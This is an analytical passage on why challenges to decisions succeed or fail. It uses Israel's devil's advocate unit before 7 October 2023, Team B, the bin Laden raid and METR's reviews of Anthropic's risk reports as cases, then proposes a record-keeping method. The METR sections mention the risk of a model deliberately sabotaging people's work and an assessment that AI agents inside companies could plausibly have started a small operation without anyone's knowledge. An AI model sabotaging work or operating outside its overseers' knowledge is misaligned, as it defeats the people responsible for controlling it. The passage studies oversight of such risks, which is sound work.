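Their own experiment compared two AI assistants that helped 21 people choose investment funds. One recommended funds. The other asked people to write down their reasons first, then commented on possible gaps. People made slightly better decisions with the comments, but the recommendations gave them more new ideas and took less effort to use. The study was small, and the task had no single right answer. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a challenger that only responds to someone's reasoning may improve it while leaving out possibilities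 they never considered.

Outside information can contain the shared mistake too. A specialist may have learned from the same mistaken textbook as everyone else. A test may check for the result that its author wrongly expects, and a search may return ten articles that all copied one false report. The source therefore has to be independent on the point in question, and a different job title or AI developer doesn't guarantee that.

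Nobody seems to have compared a challenger that has new information with one that only has instructions to disagree, using mistakes that people and AI are known to share. Chiang and colleagues' experiment could easily be adapted to do this. The researchers could mix defendants whom both RiskComp and most people had judged wrongly with others whom both had judged correctly. They could then randomly assign groups to discuss the cases with no challenger, with the original devil's advocate, or with one that also had information about which defendants RiskComp's training data had left out. If only the last version corrected more errors than it introduced, that information would be the likely reason.

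## What happens to a challenge once it has been raised?

A correct objection prevents a mistake only if it reaches someone with the authority to act, convinces that person, arrives in time and changes what people do. Before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, senior officers received several general warnings, but more specific ones did not get past the lower ranks. Outside reviewers have persuaded AI developers to correct their safety reports, but often after the models were in use. Cases like these show where challenges fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

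Small losses at each step add up. Suppose a challenger finds 80% of a company's errors, and each of the four later steps succeeds in 80% of the cases that reach it. The company then corrects 33% of its errors. If one of those steps, getting the objection in on time, succeeds in only 20% of cases, the share falls to 8%. Finding every error would raise it only to 10%.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

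Israeli military intelligence misread Egypt's intentions before Egyptian forces surprised Israel on Yom Kippur in October 1973. In 1974, it created a department to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches. Al Majalla traces the department's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, to an Aramaic phrase meaning that the opposite turned out to be true.

The unit had lost much of its standing by 2023. Bar (2024) writes in *7 October* that it had fewer officers by then and a lower-ranking commander. The Cipher Brief describes a team of only a handful of people.

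The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit challenged the prevailing view of Hamas four times in September 2023, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent notes to decision-makers in the army and the government on 21 and 26 September. He spoke at an annual strategy session on 26 September and, the next day, at a weekly debate in front of the head of military intelligence. Most of his colleagues thought Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza, but he argued that it would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

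The officer gave this account in a letter in December 2023, when he had every reason to stress that he had been right. The Cipher Brief also reports two written assessments, which it says senior officials ignored, but it may be relying on the same letter. An official Israeli inquiry released in early 2025 covers the wider failure. In 2026, a retired intelligence officer still hoped for an independent state commission (*I was caught by surprise on Oct. 7*, JNS).

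If the letter is accurate, the first note reached people with authority 16 days before the attack. They had time to act but apparently weren't convinced. The reported argument was mainly about Hamas's motives, and "confrontation" could have meant rocket fire instead of an invasion. The note's readers also knew that disagreeing was the unit's job, and people in Nemeth's experiments discounted objections that someone had been asked to make.

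Lower-ranking personnel had more specific evidence. About a year before the attack, members of Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had details of a Hamas plan for a large ground offensive. Most officials dismissed the plan as an aspiration, according to The National's *Intelligence experts discuss bitter aftermath of Israel's October 7 inquiry* (2025). Lawfare describes a report warning that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages, close to the 251 it took. Junior officers in the unit say they flagged this report to their seniors and were ignored. The Institute for Defense Analyses notes that border sentries also raised the alarm.

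A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 had warned about Hamas's training exercises. Aryeh Amidror, the intelligence officer of the army's Gaza Division, later told a court that he had directed her work on this and had arranged a discussion to question the division's assumptions. But Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* reports that he didn't invite her and scheduled the discussion for after the autumn holidays. Hamas attacked on the last day of the holidays.

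The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, also heard general warnings. *PM repeatedly warned before Oct. 7 by Halevi, Bar, Gallant* (Freiberg, 2026) describes months of letters and calls in which security chiefs told him that Israel's internal divisions were encouraging its enemies, but none of them predicted this attack. In *Warnings about weak deterrence, impending war were presented to PM* (Berman, 2026), Netanyahu's former military secretary says the same and adds that the security establishment passed on everything it knew. The evidence from Unit 8200 contradicts this unless "the security establishment" means only its leaders, who had a vague warning. The people who knew the details had too little authority to make those leaders listen.

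A final alert came hours before the attack, and this time senior officials responded. The National reports they sent up more drones and moved a small commando team to the border, but didn't mobilise the Gaza Division. About 5,000 Hamas fighters and their allies then broke through a border held by 767 troops. Netanyahu's intelligence officer had not passed the alert on to him, and his office said nobody had presented it as urgent.

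### Team B

Leaders should not simply accept what their challengers say. In 1976, after critics accused the CIA of underestimating the Soviet Union, CIA director George H. W. Bush let panels of outside experts reassess the secret evidence. The best-known panel, Team B, was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. It concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking military superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

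Team B had the prominent members and powerful supporters that Israel's unit lacked, but it was largely wrong. Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a history of the exercise, points out that it expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the actual number was 235. The team also found no evidence that the Soviets had a new way of detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might already have deployed one. By that reasoning, a lack of evidence could never count against the threat. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, later judged that nearly all of the team's criticisms were mistaken and that its corrections always made the danger look greater.

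Team B's defenders can fairly reply that the CIA's analysts did tend to assume Soviet leaders thought like Americans, but a team can find a real weakness in someone's method and still reach a worse answer. Team B's members were chosen partly because they already took a darker view of Soviet intentions, so they were likely to make the same mistakes as one another. A second panel that suspected the CIA of exaggerating the threat would at least have given readers objections from both sides.

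### The bin Laden raid

In early 2011, CIA analysts believed that Osama bin Laden might be living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Nobody had a clear picture of him there. Several groups reviewed the case before President Barack Obama decided whether to send in special forces, and their estimates varied widely. According to Mark Bowden's and Peter Bergen's histories of the operation, they included these:

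| Who | Probability that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| Lead CIA analyst | 95% |
| Most of four senior officers at the Directorate of National Intelligence who reviewed the case | About 80% |
| Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director | 60% |
| Lowest estimate from a late red team at the National Counterterrorism Center | 40% |

These people had largely the same evidence. Morell thought the differences came from experience, since people who had recently caught terrorists were confident, while those who remembered the CIA's mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons were not. The reviews widened the range of estimates Obama received but produced no new facts to narrow it. In a television interview after the raid, he described the odds as 55–45.

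Obama approved the raid anyway. Challenging a probability estimate changes a decision only if it moves the estimate across the decision-maker's threshold for acting. If Obama thought that finding bin Laden would gain twice as much as a failed raid would lose, the raid was worth ordering at any probability above one in three, and all four estimates were above that. If he had thought a failure would lose twice as much as a success would gain, the threshold would have been two in three, and his decision would have depended on whether he believed Morell or the lead analyst.

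Bin Laden was there, but that doesn't prove the lead analyst was right to be so sure. His presence was only about 2.4 times as likely on a 95% estimate as on a 40% one, so a single success is weak evidence of which estimate was better.

### METR's review of Anthropic

AI developers have begun to publish reports on how dangerous their models are, and some let outsiders challenge the reports. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined that argument in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

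Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR saw the survey questions, an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring the pace of research, and summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with employees.

The most reassuring answer on the survey was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so all 16 employees could have chosen it while believing there was a 40% chance that the model met the threshold. Five of them first chose a different answer. Anthropic went back to those five for clarification and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly said this. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. But if a company questions only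 the employees who give worrying answers, any answers that change will make the model look safer.

METR also objected that the argument considered only full automation. If AI ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously and create the same dangers.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of science. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger of the same model deliberately undermining people's work, METR similarly acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

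A reviewer can't have that reassurance before a release. METR began its official review of the research claim on 6 March, when Opus 4.6 was already on sale, and published it on 8 May. The review could improve Anthropic's later reports and decisions but came too late to affect the release.

METR expected Anthropic to acknowledge the missing survey answer and restore the word "modest", so it wrote a second version of its review that dropped only those two objections. METR (2026) published both versions and recommends the original. After Anthropic revised the sabotage report, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones, all listed in an appendix, but did not change its overall verdict.

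These corrections improved Anthropic's reports more than its conduct. Some of METR's recommendations would change its conduct, such as extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from 10% of use to nearly all of it, but Anthropic decides whether to accept them. After METR's first such review, in 2025, Anthropic largely agreed with the criticisms and published its report without waiting to settle the remaining disagreements.

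METR's independence had limits too. Anthropic could redact METR's reviews or block their publication. It blocked neither review, and its only redaction made the wording of a minor point in the sabotage review vaguer. METR accepts no payment from AI companies but acknowledges that they give it free access to models. A reviewer who needs a company's permission to do the next review has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

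### More access and more redaction

Anthropic published another *Risk Report* (2026) in August. The company had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said that month that it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold.

METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal test scores, including those of unreleased models, and interviewing employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though it warned that the finding might apply only to well-specified tasks.

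In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also said the public report understated the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

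A few days before METR published these findings on 5 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports. METR's work or Anthropic's own data may have prompted that statement. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised the company's own analysis and new safety measures in the following weeks.

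METR's reviews in 2026 differed greatly in what METR could see and publish. One, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the August report.

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage | Full report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Details of one minor point |
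| May | Automated research | Report and a private supplement | Nothing |
| October | Misaligned behaviour | Internal report only | Nothing |
| November | Acceleration of research | Internal test scores and interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could state its main conclusions freely, but redactions prevent readers from checking much of the reasoning behind them. METR thinks the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the missing details could help competitors go faster, which would increase the danger. That is a serious reason, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that sceptics now have no way to test the finding. A second reviewer with the same access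 could check METR's reasoning without making it public.

Anthropic has since loosened its control over publication. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that six METR staff now have company laptops, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. The company can no longer block what they publish. It can ask them to remove only certain information, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Reviewers with the least access, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

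Anthropic has also appointed the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for that work and already runs a joint business group with the firm, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded reviewers should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

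Anthropic compares its new arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in large banks. But METR's access still depends on company policy, whereas regulators don't need a bank's permission. Being able to publish a criticism is also weaker than being able to delay a release.

Outside reviewers also don't have to start from a developer's own argument, so they can raise dangers that the developer's report leaves out. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small operation of their own without anyone's knowledge.

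### Why famous cases can't give a success rate

To judge whether Israeli officers were unreasonable to doubt their devil's advocate, we would need to know what the unit had warned of in earlier years and how often it was right. Suppose one intelligence unit issues a single warning in ten years, a month before an attack, while another issues a warning every month for ten years and an attack follows the last one. Investigators will find an ignored warning in both cases, even though the second unit was wrong in 119 of its 120 warnings.

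A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. If Israel had sent thousands of troops to the Gaza border in September 2023, Hamas might have called off the attack. Critics could then have complained that the army had wasted money on a threat that never appeared. Investigators usually study disasters, so they see the correct warnings that leaders ignored but few that leaders accepted.

A useful record would include every challenge, whether or not anyone accepted it. Suppose an agency keeps one for five years and later establishes which of 100 challenges were right:

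| | Challenge was right | Challenge was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders accepted it | 12 | 8 |
| Leaders rejected it | 8 | 72 |

Only 20% of the challenges were right, but the leaders judged them fairly well, accepting 60% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. A historian who looked only at disasters might find only the eight correct challenges the leaders rejected, and conclude that the leaders never listened.

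The agency also has to look for errors that nobody challenged. If it finds 20, there were 40 errors in total. The challengers found half of them, and the leaders accepted valid objections to 12, or 30% of all the errors. A better challenger could help with the 20 that nobody raised, but leaders would have to handle objections differently to correct the eight errors where they rejected a valid objection.

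Each entry should be written before anyone knows the outcome. It should give the exact claim, who received it, its probability, the date by which it is expected to come true, and the evidence. The leaders should add their own estimate, their reason for accepting or rejecting the challenge, and what they did differently. METR's paired reviews already preserve part of this record, because readers can see which objections Anthropic's revisions resolved and which remained.

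Probabilities matter because a sensible warning often doesn't come true. If a unit puts the chance of an attack at 20% on 50 occasions, about ten attacks should follow, and the other 40 warnings are not mistakes. This comparison works only if the leaders didn't act on the warnings. When they did act, the agency should look for later evidence of what the opponent was planning, such as captured documents, before it records a false alarm.
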